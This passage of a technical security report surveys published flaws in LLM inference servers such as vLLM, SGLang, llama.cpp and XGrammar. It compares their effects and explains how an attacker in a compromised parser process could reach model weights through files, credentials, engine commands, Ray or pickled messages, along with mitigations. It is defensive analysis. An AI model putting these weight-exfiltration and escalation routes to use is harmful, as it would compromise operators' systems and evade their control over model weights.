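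Chat templates have also let attackers run code. They are usually written in Jinja2, whose ordinary environment lets a template reach Python's own functions. Jinja2's sandboxed environment is meant to prevent this. CERT/CC's *SGLang is vulnerable to remote code execution when rendering chat templates* describes CVE-2026-5760, in which SGLang used the ordinary environment for its reranking endpoint, which sorts documents by relevance to a query. An attacker could publish a model file with a malicious template. If an operator downloaded and loaded the file, the template's code ran when a request reached that endpoint.

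CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published its note on April 20, 2026, after getting no response from SGLang's maintainers. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 and lists all versions before 0.5.11 as affected. The Hacker News (2026) connects the mistake with a critical 2024 flaw in llama_cpp_python, a Python package for using llama.cpp, and with a flaw that vLLM fixed in late 2025.

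The attacker in the SGLang case supplies the model, so its weights are of no value to them. They might want users' prompts, cloud credentials, or other models stored on the same machine. The faulty code is in SGLang's HTTP endpoints, which run in the main process, while the weights are in the Scheduler, so the separation protects weights that the attacker already has.

### Memory errors that might give control

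For some flaws, such as CVE-2025-62164, nobody has shown publicly whether an attacker could do more than crash the server. This flaw involves prompt embeddings that a client sends as a sparse array. To expand the array, the server fills a block of memory with zeros and then writes each listed value at its listed position. If a position lies beyond the array's declared size, a program that doesn't check positions writes the value outside the block.

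PyTorch, the machine-learning library that vLLM uses for this, can check the positions. According to OSV's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2026), PyTorch 2.8.0 left these checks off by default, and vLLM did not turn them on. vLLM's developers had guarded against a better-known danger in the same line of code. They loaded the array in a mode that stops Python's pickle format from running code, but the array could still corrupt memory after it loaded.

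The flaw affected vLLM versions 0.10.2 and 0.11.0. OSV's entry lists a crash as the established effect and code execution as a possibility. Code execution is worth taking seriously because the attacker chooses both the value and the position, which is far more control than an overflow usually gives. The faulty code was in vLLM's request-handling layer, so it ran in the API server process.

vLLM needed more than one attempt to fix this. A follow-up, CVE-2026-56340, concerns the same missing check for multimodal embeddings, which stand in for pictures or audio. It affected versions from 0.10.2 until 0.13.0. According to NixOS's *vLLM*, an entry in that Linux project's security tracker, the earlier fix had only turned the feature off by default and left the underlying fault in place. Operators who turned it back on were still exposed. The later flaw in which parallel checks switched off each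 other's validation, CVE-2026-73557, also let malformed sparse arrays through. That makes three published flaws from a single dangerous operation.

Experts disagree about how severe the follow-up flaw is. VulnCheck's *vLLM* rates its effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, which would fit an attacker taking over the server. NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) assigns the same missing check no loss of confidentiality or integrity, which would fit a crash. Nobody has published an exploit that settles the disagreement.

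Tokenizers have had memory errors too. CVE-2025-52566 was in the tokenizer of llama.cpp, which is written in C++, unlike Hugging Face's Rust library. Before copying token numbers into a buffer, the program compares how many there are with how many will fit. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-52566 Detail* (2025), llama.cpp mixed signed and unsigned numbers in this comparison, and crafted text could make it write past the end of the buffer. The same 32 bits can mean 4,294,967,295 as an unsigned number and −1 as a signed one, so a huge count misread as negative would pass the check for any buffer.

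llama.cpp fixed the flaw in build b5721 in June 2025. MITRE's *llama.cpp tokenizer signed vs. unsigned heap overflow* (2025) scores it at 8.6 and classes it as a local attack that requires some action by the user, such as running llama.cpp on a hostile text. This may understate the risk to a network server, which tokenizes whatever its clients send, although an operator's limits on request size might have kept the necessary text out.

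llama.cpp's server tokenizes text in the same process as the model by default, so an attacker who used this overflow to take control of the process would have had immediate access to the weights. The other memory errors described here would have left an attacker in a vLLM or SGLang process with no weights in memory.

### Requests to machines inside the network

Parsing a web address can be dangerous even when the server never decodes what it downloads. vLLM's media loader originally fetched any address that a client gave for a picture, audio clip or video. OSV's *vLLM is vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) through MediaConnector class* (2025) describes the flaw, CVE-2025-6242, which affected versions from 0.5.0 until 0.11.0. vLLM restricted which local files a client could name, but not which network addresses. A client could name a machine on the operator's internal network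 and learn from the response time or error message whether anything was running there.

The attacker could also cause side effects. For example, in a cluster run by llm-d, an internal service might accept reports of how full each engine's cache is. The attacker could make vLLM send this service a false report, which might lead llm-d to start or stop servers for no reason. A firewall around vLLM can't easily prevent this, because the requests come from a trusted server and the firewall can't detect that a client prompted them.

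vLLM's answer was the allowlist of media domains, which operators can turn on. For some time, attackers could get past it. In CVE-2026-24779, vLLM checked the address with one Python library and downloaded it with another. OSV's *vLLM vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) through MediaConnector* explains that the two libraries follow different standards and disagree about the meaning of a backslash. A crafted address could therefore have a permitted host name according to the check and a different host name according to the downloader. Version 0.14.1 fixed this in January or early February 2026, along with the video flaw.

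The danger came from parsing the same untrusted text twice, because two URL libraries can disagree even if neither has a bug. A safer design parses the address once and has the downloader use the result. The same rule applies when an operator splits parsing between processes or machines, since a sandboxed fetcher and the main server can also disagree if each parses the address separately.

Among the flaws described here, only the one in LMDeploy's image loader is known to have been used by a real attacker, and the target was a decoy. Igor Stepansky of Orca Security found the flaw, according to The Hacker News (2026). Besides probing the internal network, the attacker tried an administrative command that disconnects one LMDeploy engine from another, according to Sysdig. The command required no authentication by default. The attacker sent it empty, without the required engine identifier, so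 it was probably a test.

Request forgery may let an attacker reach the weights without running any code on the server. Sysdig points out that GPU machines often have broad cloud permissions, including access to the storage that holds model files, so anyone who obtained the machine's cloud credentials could download the model. Sysdig doesn't report that its attacker got any credentials. Because a credential file is not a picture, an attacker also needs a way to make the server reveal the file's contents. Sysdig still considers this kind of access more useful to an intruder than many code-execution bugs.

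### Crashes, exhaustion and mixed-up pictures

Other parser flaws only interrupt the service. Embeddings with the wrong shape could crash vLLM's engine, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026), which covers CVE-2025-62372. Until they upgraded, operators could refuse all images and other media, which would leave a vision model of little use, or restrict access to trusted users with an API key. As with the placeholder flaw, CVE-2026-44222, isolating the parser would not prevent the crash, because the parser would still pass on the bad data.

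Tokenizer code can also exhaust a server's resources without any memory error. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026010936* (2026) lists CVE-2025-46560, in which crafted input did this while vLLM prepared text for a multimodal model. The flaw in the Nemotron-VL code that Ferris reported in October 2026 lets images exhaust the server's memory. Running the parser in a separate process with a memory cap would help, provided that reaching the cap ends only the parser and the server can start another.

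One flaw could make vLLM answer a question about the wrong picture. vLLM identifies stored images by a hash, which it once calculated from the pixel values alone. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026010788* gives the example of two images, one 30 by 100 and the other 100 by 30. Both have 3,000 pixels, and if their bytes are in the same order, they get the same hash even though they look different. The server could then reuse the stored result for one picture when a client sent the other. This could leak data between users, although two unrelated photographs would almost never match by accident.

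### What ordinary bugs do

Security advisories cover flaws that somebody considered dangerous, so they give a poor idea of what a typical parser bug does. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader sample of 929 bugs in llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. The team started with 2,488 closed GitHub bug reports from before December 2024 and sampled randomly from each project. Two researchers classified every bug by symptom and cause, and a third settled disagreements.

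Crashes were the most common symptom, at 65% of the bugs. Another 13% produced wrong output, 11% broke a particular feature, and the rest caused poor performance, hangs or hidden errors. Only 41 bugs, about 4%, came from handling input and output, which is close to what parsing means here.

| Cause within input and output | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Incorrect tokenization | 12 |
| Incorrect request parsing | 10 |
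| Poor handling of pictures and other media | 9 |
| Incorrect output format | 5 |
| Incorrect detokenization | 3 |
| Incorrect character encoding | 2 |

Of these 41 bugs, 16 (39%) caused a crash, well below the rate for all bugs. Another 13 gave wrong output, nine broke a feature, two made the server hang, and one affected performance. One bug made llama.cpp hang without warning when a request contained a malformed system prompt. Another made its tokenizer split words such as "china" incorrectly.

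These figures support the view that most parser bugs are nuisances. They do not measure how often an attacker could gain control, because Liu and colleagues recorded what users noticed. None of their six symptoms is a takeover, but a crash can be the visible sign of a memory error that a skilled attacker could exploit. The researchers acknowledge that relying on GitHub reports may bias the results. This bias matters a great deal for security because people who find a vulnerability often report it privately, and the sample excluded open reports.

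Honest users also rarely send the inputs that attackers send. An ordinary video doesn't assign its brightness data to a colour plane, so the flaw behind CVE-2026-22778 could remain in a popular server for many months without any user reporting a crash. The study also predates every vLLM and SGLang flaw described above, and these servers have since added more parsing code to handle video and tool calls.

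### The published flaws compared

The table covers flaws that an attacker can reach through a request, a linked file or a model file. It leaves out known flaws in grammar compilers and in the code that exchanges pickle data between processes. It also leaves out the LMCache flaw that The Hacker News reported in October 2026, because attackers reach it through the cache's own network address. Where an advisory doesn't name the affected process, the entry is inferred from the location of the faulty code and the server's design.

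| Flaw | Component | Process | Effect | Evidence of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22778 | vLLM video decoder | API server, no weights | Control of the process | Published method; no confirmed attacks at disclosure |
| CVE-2025-9141 | vLLM tool-call parser | API server, no weights | Control of the process | None in the advisory |
| CVE-2026-5760 | SGLang chat template | Main process, no weights | Control, through a hostile model file | Public demonstration |
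| CVE-2025-62164 | vLLM prompt embeddings | API server, no weights | Crash; control possible | None in the advisory |
| CVE-2026-56340 | vLLM multimodal embeddings | Not stated | Crash; control disputed | None in the advisory |
| CVE-2025-52566 | llama.cpp tokenizer | Single server process, with weights | Memory overwrite; control possible | Public demonstration |
| CVE-2025-6242 and CVE-2026-24779 | vLLM media loader | API server, no weights | Requests to internal machines | None in the advisories |
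| CVE-2026-33626 | LMDeploy image loader | Not stated | Requests to internal machines | Attack on a decoy server |
| CVE-2025-62372 | vLLM multimodal embeddings | Engine crashes | Crash | None in the advisory |
| CVE-2026-44222 | vLLM placeholder tokens | Tokenized in the API server; fails where the model runs | Crash | Reproduced by its finders |
| CVE-2025-46560 | vLLM multimodal text preparation | Not stated | Resource exhaustion | None in the bulletin |
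| CVE-2026-116177 | vLLM image code for Nemotron-VL | Not stated | Memory exhaustion | None reported |

Three of these flaws let an attacker take control of a process by a known route, and three more might, so parser flaws can do more than cause crashes. In vLLM and SGLang, the flaws with a known route to control were all in processes that have no weights in memory. The projects had split these processes for speed, but the split also gave the weights some protection. An attacker's commands could still use the server's other permissions.

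The last column may understate how much attackers have used these flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) labels many flaws by whether they have been exploited, and "poc" (proof of concept) means that a demonstration is public. CISA gave the llama.cpp flaw this label on the day the flaw was published. GCVE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) shows that CISA made its decision on the SGLang flaw 34 minutes after publication. Labels assigned that early can't reflect later attacks. CISA also keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, but the LMDeploy flaw was not on it when Sysdig published its account of an attack. A missing entry therefore doesn't prove that a flaw has gone unused, and companies whose weights are stolen may never notice or may choose not to disclose it.

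The number of rows in the table is a poor measure of how often parsers fail. One dangerous operation in vLLM, the expansion of sparse arrays, has three CVE numbers, and the media loader's unrestricted downloads have two. The video attack also combines flaws from two entries, one for FFmpeg and one for vLLM. NVD lists the vLLM entry under exposure of sensitive information in a log file, because formally it covers the leaked address, so a count of vLLM's memory errors by category would miss the most complete memory-corruption attack in the table.

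Dates and version ranges can also be misleading. Python's advisory database published four of these vLLM flaws within 20 seconds of each other on July 7, 2026, apparently in a bulk import. All four have identifiers beginning with PYSEC-2026, although three were found in 2025. The entry for the allowlist bypass lists every vLLM version back to 0.0.1 as affected, although many of those versions had no allowlist.

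A high count may also mean that more people are looking for flaws. vLLM has the most entries in the table because it is popular, publishes detailed advisories and attracts researchers. A server with few entries may be safer, or its maintainers may be slower to respond, as SGLang's were to CERT/CC. AI tools are now finding flaws so quickly that counts will probably rise even where the code is improving. Turning any of these counts into a rate would also require knowing how many servers ran each vulnerable configuration and for how long, and nobody publishes those figures.

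## Grammar engines, which run at every generated token

A grammar engine is code that keeps a model's answer in a required format. It has to run before every token of the answer and then receive the token the model chose. If it ran in a separate process from the weights, a 500-token answer would send its data across the process boundary 500 times, while the photograph of the receipt crosses only once. This makes the grammar engine the hardest parser to move to a separate process, and it often runs in the same one as the weights.

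### A schema that allows only "yes" or "no"

Suppose the expenses app asks whether a receipt includes alcohol and sends the schema `{"enum": ["yes", "no"]}`. JSON puts text in quotation marks, so the only valid answers are `"yes"` and `"no"`, quotation marks included. Suppose also that the model's vocabulary has only eight tokens, in this order: `"`, `yes`, `y`, `es`, `no`, `maybe`, `7` and an end marker.

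The grammar engine compiles the schema into an automaton, a map of the possible positions in the answer and the characters that lead from one to the next. At each step it looks up the current position and marks every vocabulary entry as allowed (1) or forbidden (0). These bits form the mask.

| Answer so far | Allowed tokens | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `"` | 1000 0000 |
| `"` | `yes`, `y`, `no` | 0110 1000 |
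| `"y` | `es` | 0001 0000 |
| `"yes` | `"` | 1000 0000 |
| `"yes"` | End marker | 0000 0001 |

The server applies the mask by setting the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, which gives it a probability of zero. If the model gives `maybe` a probability of 60%, `yes` 24%, `no` 12% and `y` 4% at the second step, the mask removes `maybe` and the other three keep their proportions, becoming 60%, 30% and 10%. The sampler then picks one of them, and the engine moves to the matching position in the automaton.

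A mask needs one bit per vocabulary entry. For a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, that is 16 KB, which vLLM stores as 4,000 integers of 32 bits each. Speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the main model checks them together, needs a mask for each guess and one more for the token after them. With three guesses, a request needs 64 KB of masks per step.

Real schemas nest lists and objects inside each other, so the engine also has to track which brackets are open. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) uses a pushdown automaton, which keeps this record on a stack. Testing 128,000 tokens against the stack at every step would be slow, so XGrammar tests most of them in advance. For general JSON and the Llama 3.1 vocabulary, only 1,134 tokens depend on the stack, and an analysis of what can follow each rule cuts that to 120. With these shortcuts, XGrammar produced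 a JSON mask in under 40 microseconds.

### Compilation and masking

During compilation, which normally happens once per request, the engine parses the hostile schema itself, builds the automaton, and stores the tokens it can check in advance. At every step, the masking code takes the compiled automaton and the model's latest token as input. It never reads the schema, but whoever wrote the schema determined the automaton's shape.

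This division is clear in XGrammar's default mode and much less clear elsewhere. llguidance, the Rust engine, does most of its computation while the model generates tokens. IBM's *llguidance-1.7.5 metadata and description* gives about 50 microseconds per mask for a 128,000-token vocabulary and no significant start-up time.

A tool-calling request may offer the model hundreds of tools, and compiling all their schemas in advance delays the first token. In *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026), XGrammar's developers also postpone much of this work until the model reaches the part of the grammar that needs it. In one test, this change alone cut preparation from 4,960 to 612 milliseconds but raised the time per mask from 46 to 722 microseconds. Further optimizations reduced these to about 5 milliseconds and 126 microseconds. The documentation for XGrammar's *xgr.GrammarCompiler* describes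 a similar mode, off by default.

### Where vLLM and TensorRT-LLM run each stage

vLLM runs both stages in the engine core, whichever engine the operator uses. One manager in vLLM's code looks after every request that has a schema. It compiles schemas in a pool of threads, fills the masks at each step, and sends them as a plain array to the GPU workers. The masks therefore already cross a process boundary, except on a single GPU with the default setting.

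vLLM first checks each schema in the API server process, where XGrammar parses it without compiling it. A hostile schema can therefore pass through the same C++ parser in two processes. If XGrammar reports an error during the check, vLLM rejects the request. It can't handle a memory fault this way, because the operating system ends the process before Python can respond.

Developers may move masking into the process that holds the weights to make it faster. In September 2025, vLLM contributor wangyxbh (2025) proposed computing masks in the GPU worker's code while the GPU was working, so that masking wouldn't add delay. That would have put masking in the same process as the weights on servers of every size. vLLM's current code still fills the masks in the manager.

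TensorRT-LLM runs both stages in the same process as the weights. The operator chooses XGrammar or llguidance in a configuration file, according to NVIDIA's *Guided Decoding*. In NVIDIA's design for speculative decoding, the GPU runs several rounds of the small and large models as one prepared sequence, and waits for a mask from the CPU before it chooses each token. An engine in another process would have to send masks several times within that sequence.

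### Four published flaws in XGrammar

XGrammar keeps compiled grammars in memory so that it doesn't have to recompile repeated schemas. According to the AI vulnerability database AVID, which lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32381, this cache had no size limit before version 0.1.18. GitLab's *GHSA-hf3c-wxg2-49q9* (2025) describes how an attacker could exploit the flaw against vLLM by sending a stream of very short requests, each with a different schema. Dong and colleagues' compiled JSON grammar took up 0.46 MB. At that size, about 140,000 schemas would fill 64 GB of memory, and an attacker sending 100 a second could reach that number in 23 minutes.

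vLLM fixed this in version 0.8.4, and vLLM's *backend xgrammar* shows that it now gives the cache a memory limit. XGrammar's own default is still no limit, so the developers of any other server have to set one themselves. Outlines, another engine that vLLM supports, had a similar weakness. It stored compiled grammars on disk, and vLLM switched this on by default, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-29770 Detail*.

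The second flaw, CVE-2025-57809, was infinite recursion. Grammars often define a rule in terms of itself, for example to let a list contain other lists. But if a rule begins with itself, a poorly written parser may expand it forever. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-57809* reports that recursive grammars could make XGrammar use up its stack and crash. It places the fault in the matcher, the code that steps through the automaton. XGrammar does this during both compilation and masking, so moving only the compiler to another process might not have protected the server.

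CVE-2025-58446 came from an attempt to make XGrammar faster. Version 0.1.23 introduced a grammar optimizer that ran extremely slowly on grammars of more than 100,000 characters, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-58446* (2025). A schema with a very long list of permitted values was enough to trigger the slowdown, which the next version fixed.

The most recent of the four is CVE-2026-25048, published on March 5, 2026. Safety's *CVE-2026-25048* describes a rule with about 30,000 layers of nested parentheses that exhausts the stack or the memory of XGrammar's compiler. A recursive parser calls itself for each opening parenthesis, and each call uses some of the stack. If the stack is 8 MB, a common size on Linux, 30,000 nested calls have less than 280 bytes each. The attacker needs only about 60,000 characters. XGrammar fixed the flaw in version 0.1.32. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-25048* dates the fix for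 its own inference server to March 25.

All four advisories describe only denial of service, and no published flaw in XGrammar, llguidance or Outlines appears to have allowed code execution. The known code-execution flaw in vLLM's handling of tool calls was in the parser that reads the model's answer, which is separate from the grammar engine. The two stack flaws are also unlikely to give an attacker control, because operating systems normally leave an inaccessible region of memory beyond the end of the stack. A parser that overruns the stack hits this region, and the process crashes.

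That is reassuring, but it covers less than a year of advisories. Dong and colleagues' version of XGrammar had 12,000 lines of C++. Li and colleagues have since replaced its pushdown automaton with a different parsing method and added new caches. An out-of-bounds write in that code could be much more serious than a stack overflow, particularly in TensorRT-LLM or single-GPU vLLM, where the attacker would already be in the process that holds the weights.

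### How one schema can stop every request

Every request to a vLLM server depends on the engine core. If XGrammar crashes in any of the engine core's threads, the operating system ends the whole process, and all users lose their unfinished answers, including those who never sent a schema. On a single GPU, the crash also ends the process that loaded the model, so the server has to reload the weights before it can answer again. The attacker can then resend the same schema. Red Hat rates the recursion flaw as important, at 7.5 out of 10, partly because one crafted grammar can reliably cause the crash.

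Users can crash a server by accident. Jason-CKY (2025) found that an invalid schema, regular expression or grammar could crash vLLM's API server when the operator had left the choice of engine on "auto". If XGrammar rejected a schema, vLLM treated this as a missing feature in XGrammar and passed the schema to llguidance without checking it again. The project merged a fix in May 2025.

A schema that is slow to compile causes less damage than a crash, because vLLM sets that request aside and carries on with the others. However, the thread pool has only eight threads on a machine with 16 processor cores, so eight very slow schemas could hold up everyone else's structured requests. Slow masking is worse because it delays every user in the batch, since the model can't finish a step until the mask for every structured request is ready. According to llama.cpp's documentation, llguidance's slowest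 mask in a large benchmark took 20 milliseconds, 400 times its average.

### Compiling in a restricted process

The server could compile each schema in a restricted process and send the finished automaton to the engine. XGrammar already has most of the tools for this. XGrammar's *Serialization* explains how to convert a compiled grammar to JSON and back, and lists communication between processes and servers as one use. Any problems caused by nested parentheses, the slow optimizer or the growing cache would then occur in the restricted process. If it crashed, only the requests it was compiling would fail.

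The engine then has to deserialize the automaton, rebuilding it in memory from the JSON. XGrammar checks that the JSON is valid and follows the expected format, that both sides use the same format version, and that the grammar matches the model's tokenizer. These checks catch accidental errors, but the documentation contains no guarantee that they catch an automaton built by an attacker, such as one with 100 positions and a link to position 5,000. Before relying on this boundary, a developer would need to check every link and token number in the deserialized automaton and limit its size.

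A valid automaton may still trigger a flaw in the masking code. Compiling grammars separately also fits poorly with newer engines. XGrammar has to build all its masks before it can convert a grammar to JSON, which cancels the benefit of postponing them. llguidance does so little in advance that a separate compiler would leave most of the work in the engine.

### Sending only the masks

Running both stages outside the engine makes the boundary much simpler. The engine sends each new token number to the grammar process and receives a mask of 4,000 integers. It only has to check that the mask has the right length and allows at least one token, so the sampler has something to choose. No other pattern of bits can damage the engine's memory, and the engine never handles the schema or the automaton. If the grammar process crashes, the engine can fail the structured requests and continue with the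 others.

A compromised grammar process could still do harm through its masks. A mask that allows only one token forces the model to write that token, so an attacker who controlled the masks could dictate another user's answer word for word. In the expenses app, the answer could include a tool call, which the app would then run. Giving each customer a separate grammar process would prevent this.

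Moving the grammar engine to a separate process requires an exchange between processes at every token, and that exchange has to fit within the time of the model's own step. Developers also have to move other work. In vLLM, for example, the structured output manager runs a reasoning parser, because the schema usually applies only after the model has finished reasoning. It also loads the tokenizer, because it needs the text of each token to build a mask. A tokens-only engine, which skips the tokenizer, therefore appears unable to enforce a schema with the current code.

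On one GPU, vLLM's "mp" setting already provides part of this protection for the weights, because the worker that holds them receives masks instead of schemas. But the engine core still runs the grammar engine and schedules everyone's requests, so a crash in the grammar engine can still interrupt all of them.

### Approved schemas

Many applications use a few fixed schemas. The operator could compile these at startup and let each request select one by name, so that no outsider's schema reaches the compiler. For the expenses app, this would be easy and have almost no downside, and it would have kept outsiders from triggering any of the four XGrammar flaws.

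It doesn't work for a public service whose customers write their own schemas, and it is awkward for agents that choose from a large set of tools. Li and colleagues drew tools at random from a pool of 1,908 and found that no two of their 100 requests had the same complete grammar. But the requests had many parts in common, and with 100 tools per request, the engine could reuse about 80% of the smaller structures. An operator could therefore approve individual tools and let the engine combine them, though the combinations would still need compiling.

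### A memory-safe engine with limits

An operator who keeps the grammar engine in the same process as the model weights can at least switch from XGrammar to llguidance, which has been heavily used. According to a post on llguidance's own site, OpenAI had adopted it for its Structured Outputs feature by May 2025.

The operator has to make sure that hostile text goes to llguidance. vLLM's "auto" setting tries XGrammar first, so the operator should name llguidance explicitly. In an older version of vLLM's engine, a client could still ask for XGrammar in the request. llama.cpp can send JSON schemas to llguidance if the operator enables it, but grammars in llama.cpp's own format still go to its C++ code unless they begin with a special marker.

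llguidance has drawbacks in speed and features. Li and colleagues measured it at about 250 microseconds per token for one tool-calling format and more than 1,000 for another, while its developers report 50 for JSON schemas. In the same tests, SGLang with llguidance returned empty answers from one small model. Li and colleagues develop the rival engine and tested an older version of llguidance, so an operator should repeat the test on their own model. In TensorRT-LLM, llguidance doesn't support structural tags, a format for mixing free text with tool calls.

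Rust alone would not have prevented any of the four flaws, so llguidance also needs limits. Capping schema length helps, but it can reject legitimate schemas, since one public collection includes real ones of more than 200,000 lines. It also lets through short schemas that expand enormously. A schema can require a list of 100,000 items in a few dozen characters, and a simple compiler would create automaton positions for every item, so the server also needs to limit nesting, repetition and the size of the compiled result.

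Time limits are harder to enforce inside the engine. A server can kill a stuck process at any time, but it can't safely kill a stuck thread and can only stop waiting for it. When vLLM checks a request, it puts a timeout on regular expressions but not on JSON schemas or full grammars.

| Option | Hostile data the engine still handles | Who is affected if a schema crashes the grammar code | Main drawback |
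|---|---|---|---|
| Compile in a restricted process | The compiled automaton | One or a few requests during compilation; everyone during masking | Needs a safe deserializer |
| Run both stages outside | The masks | Requests that use the same grammar process | An exchange at every token |
| Approved schemas only | None from the schema | Nobody, unless an approved schema is faulty | Customers can't write their own |
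| llguidance with limits | The whole schema, in Rust | Everyone | Speed and missing features |

Approved schemas are the best choice wherever the application allows them. For a public service, llguidance with strict limits is the quickest improvement. A proxy can also refuse kinds of input that customers don't need. For example, vLLM accepts regular expressions and full grammars as well as JSON schemas, and the nested parentheses arrived in a full grammar. Sending only the masks protects the weights better than compiling in a restricted process. It is worth the extra engineering where one customer's schema must not interrupt service for other customers, or where the weights would attract a capable thief.

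## Whether a compromised parsing process can still reach the weights

Suppose an attacker has used a malicious video to run code in vLLM's API server process, on a machine with several GPUs. The process boundary keeps that code out of the GPU workers' memory, but the attacker may still reach the weights through other resources the processes share. In a default installation they share many, and the attacker can reach the weights in several ways without exploiting a second flaw.

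No published attack appears to have compromised a parser and then stolen model weights. The evidence for these routes comes from vLLM's documentation and code, and from researchers' demonstrations of individual steps.

### Files, credentials and accounts

The easiest route to the weights is through the disk. Because vLLM's processes normally share a user account, an attacker who compromises the API server could copy the weight files without accessing a GPU. These files usually sit in the same directory as the tokenizer and configuration, which the API server needs.

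An attacker could also download the model with a Hugging Face token or cloud storage key found in the server's environment variables. vLLM's security guide suggests supplying credentials through a secrets manager, a mounted file or a short-lived subprocess instead. A mounted file helps only if the API server's account can't read it.

Removing a credential from the API server's environment may not be enough. Linux exposes each process's environment through a file under `/proc`, and the guide warns that another process under the same account may be able to read that file. Running the two processes under different accounts, or in separate containers with no account in common, prevents this, as the guide suggests. The guide also recommends the `hidepid=2` option, but that doesn't help when the processes share an account, because it only hides processes belonging to other accounts.

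If the attack code can attach to a worker as a debugger does, it can make the worker run code that copies the weights off the GPU. Many Linux systems let a process attach only to its own descendants, but this helps little here because vLLM's workers usually descend from the API server. A stricter setting turns attaching off altogether.

vLLM's cache directory is a slower route. The server stores compiled code and tuning results there, by default under the account's home directory. According to the guide, it loads them without checking their integrity, and some of the formats can run code. An attacker in the API server could plant a file that runs the next time a worker loads the cache. The operator might trigger it by fixing the video decoder and restarting the server. Anyone cleaning up after a break-in should therefore delete the caches as well as install the patch.

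GPU access is a less direct route to the weights. The GPU driver keeps different programs' memory apart, so an attacker who can open the GPU device still can't read a worker's weights without finding a flaw in the driver. An API server that only decodes files on the CPU doesn't need GPU access, but some operators may want to grant it. A vLLM pull request on GitHub describes passing arrays between processes without copying them off the GPU, which is useful if the front end decodes video on the GPU.

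Separate accounts don't close network ports. vLLM coordinates its workers with PyTorch Distributed, even on one machine. The guide warns that this opens a service on all network interfaces by default. PyTorch accepts connections to that service from anywhere without checks. A firewall at the edge of the machine keeps outsiders away from the port, but attack code in the API server is already behind the firewall and can still connect.

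### Commands the engine accepts

Attack code in the API server can also use the server's legitimate channel to the engine core. In mid-2025, vLLM's client code included commands to add an adapter, wake a sleeping engine, and save the model's state to a path that the caller supplies. An attacker could use the save command to write the weights to disk and then read the files.

The guide describes an HTTP endpoint, `/collective_rpc`, that lets callers run methods of their choice on the engine, which it calls "extremely dangerous". The endpoint exists only in development mode, so outsiders can't reach it when that mode is off. But the guide also says that plug-ins loaded into the API server can call a function of the same name directly, and tells operators to treat such plug-ins as trusted code. Attack code in the API server process presumably has the same access, even when development mode is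 off.

OpenSSH's privileged monitor accepted no request from its unprivileged child that would return the private key. An engine designed to treat the API server as hostile would work the same way, accepting requests to generate or cancel an answer but taking administrative commands only through a channel the parser can't open.

### Ray clusters

Some operators spread vLLM over several machines with Ray, a framework for running Python programs on a cluster. vLLM treats the cluster as a single trust domain, so it does not try to protect one part from another. This follows from Ray's security model, in which anyone who can connect to a cluster can run code on any machine in it. An attacker who controls the API server could therefore use Ray to run code on a machine that holds the weights.

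Credentials also spread through the cluster. In multi-machine deployments that use vLLM's newer Ray executor, the main process copies its environment variables to the workers, apart from a short list of exceptions. Operators can add exceptions in a configuration file, which helps when the workers are less trusted than the main process but doesn't protect against an attacker who starts in the main process.

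### ShadowMQ: messages that run code

Two processes under separate accounts still have to exchange messages, and the message format can undo the separation. Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include calls to any function. The sender of a pickled message can therefore run code in the process that unpickles it.

Oligo Security, which sells tools for detecting attacks on running software, found this problem in several inference servers. In 2024 its researchers noticed that Meta's Llama Stack received messages through a ZeroMQ function that unpickles whatever arrives, on a socket with no authentication. They then found nearly identical code in TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied the code from project to project, a pattern Oligo named ShadowMQ. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with a comment that it was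 adapted from vLLM.

The researchers demonstrated code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server. They also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the public internet, some of them clearly on production inference servers. An outside attacker can use ShadowMQ to get in through these sockets. An attacker who already controls a parser can use it as the second step of an attack, and a firewall can't block that step because the parser needs the channel for its work.

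vLLM's case, CVE-2025-30165, shows that second step most clearly. When vLLM's old engine, called V0, split a model across several machines, the secondary machines connected to the primary one and unpickled what it sent them. NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail* describes this as an "escalation point", because an attacker who had taken over the primary machine could go on to take over the rest. If the model were split evenly between two machines, the attacker would go from half the weights in GPU memory to all of them. An attacker elsewhere on the local network could also try to redirect the secondary machines' traffic to a malicious sender.

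vLLM's maintainers decided not to fix the flaw. V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0, the fix would have required invasive changes, and they expected few people to use the affected setup. They advised those people to run it on a secure network. That keeps impostors out, but it would not help if the attacker entered the primary machine through a video in an ordinary request. OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2026) lists 0.10.0 as the first version without the flaw.

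In SGLang, the same mistake undermined a design that keeps the image decoder on another machine. Orca Security reported in March 2026 that two optional features unpickled messages from anyone who could reach their ports. One of the flaws, CVE-2026-3060, is in the feature that receives data from separate encoder workers. With the affected setting, the encoder sends its results to the Scheduler, the process that holds SGLang's weights. An attacker who took over the image decoder could have sent the Scheduler a pickled message and run code in that process.

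CERT/CC proposed a patch that made SGLang's broker, the component with the other flaw, accept only local connections by default. The patch also switched messages to msgpack, a format that carries data without instructions. If msgpack couldn't read a message, the patched code would still try pickle, so an attacker could send a pickled message. Orca considers that acceptable during a transition because only a local attacker could exploit it, but a compromised parser on the same machine is a local attacker. SGLang's maintainers had not merged the patch when Orca published its account.

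### Why a signature is not enough

NVIDIA chose a different remedy for CVE-2025-23254, a flaw in TensorRT-LLM. The flaw affected all versions before 0.18.2, and exploiting it required local access to the server, according to GCVE (2025). An advisory from the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) says the flaw is in the sockets that TensorRT-LLM's processes use to communicate. Oligo reports an NVD score of 9.3 (critical), while vuln.today's *CVE-2025-23254* reports 8.8.

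NVIDIA kept pickle and added an HMAC, a signature made with a secret key that sender and receiver share. The sender calculates a short tag from the key K and the message m:

tag = HMAC(K, m)

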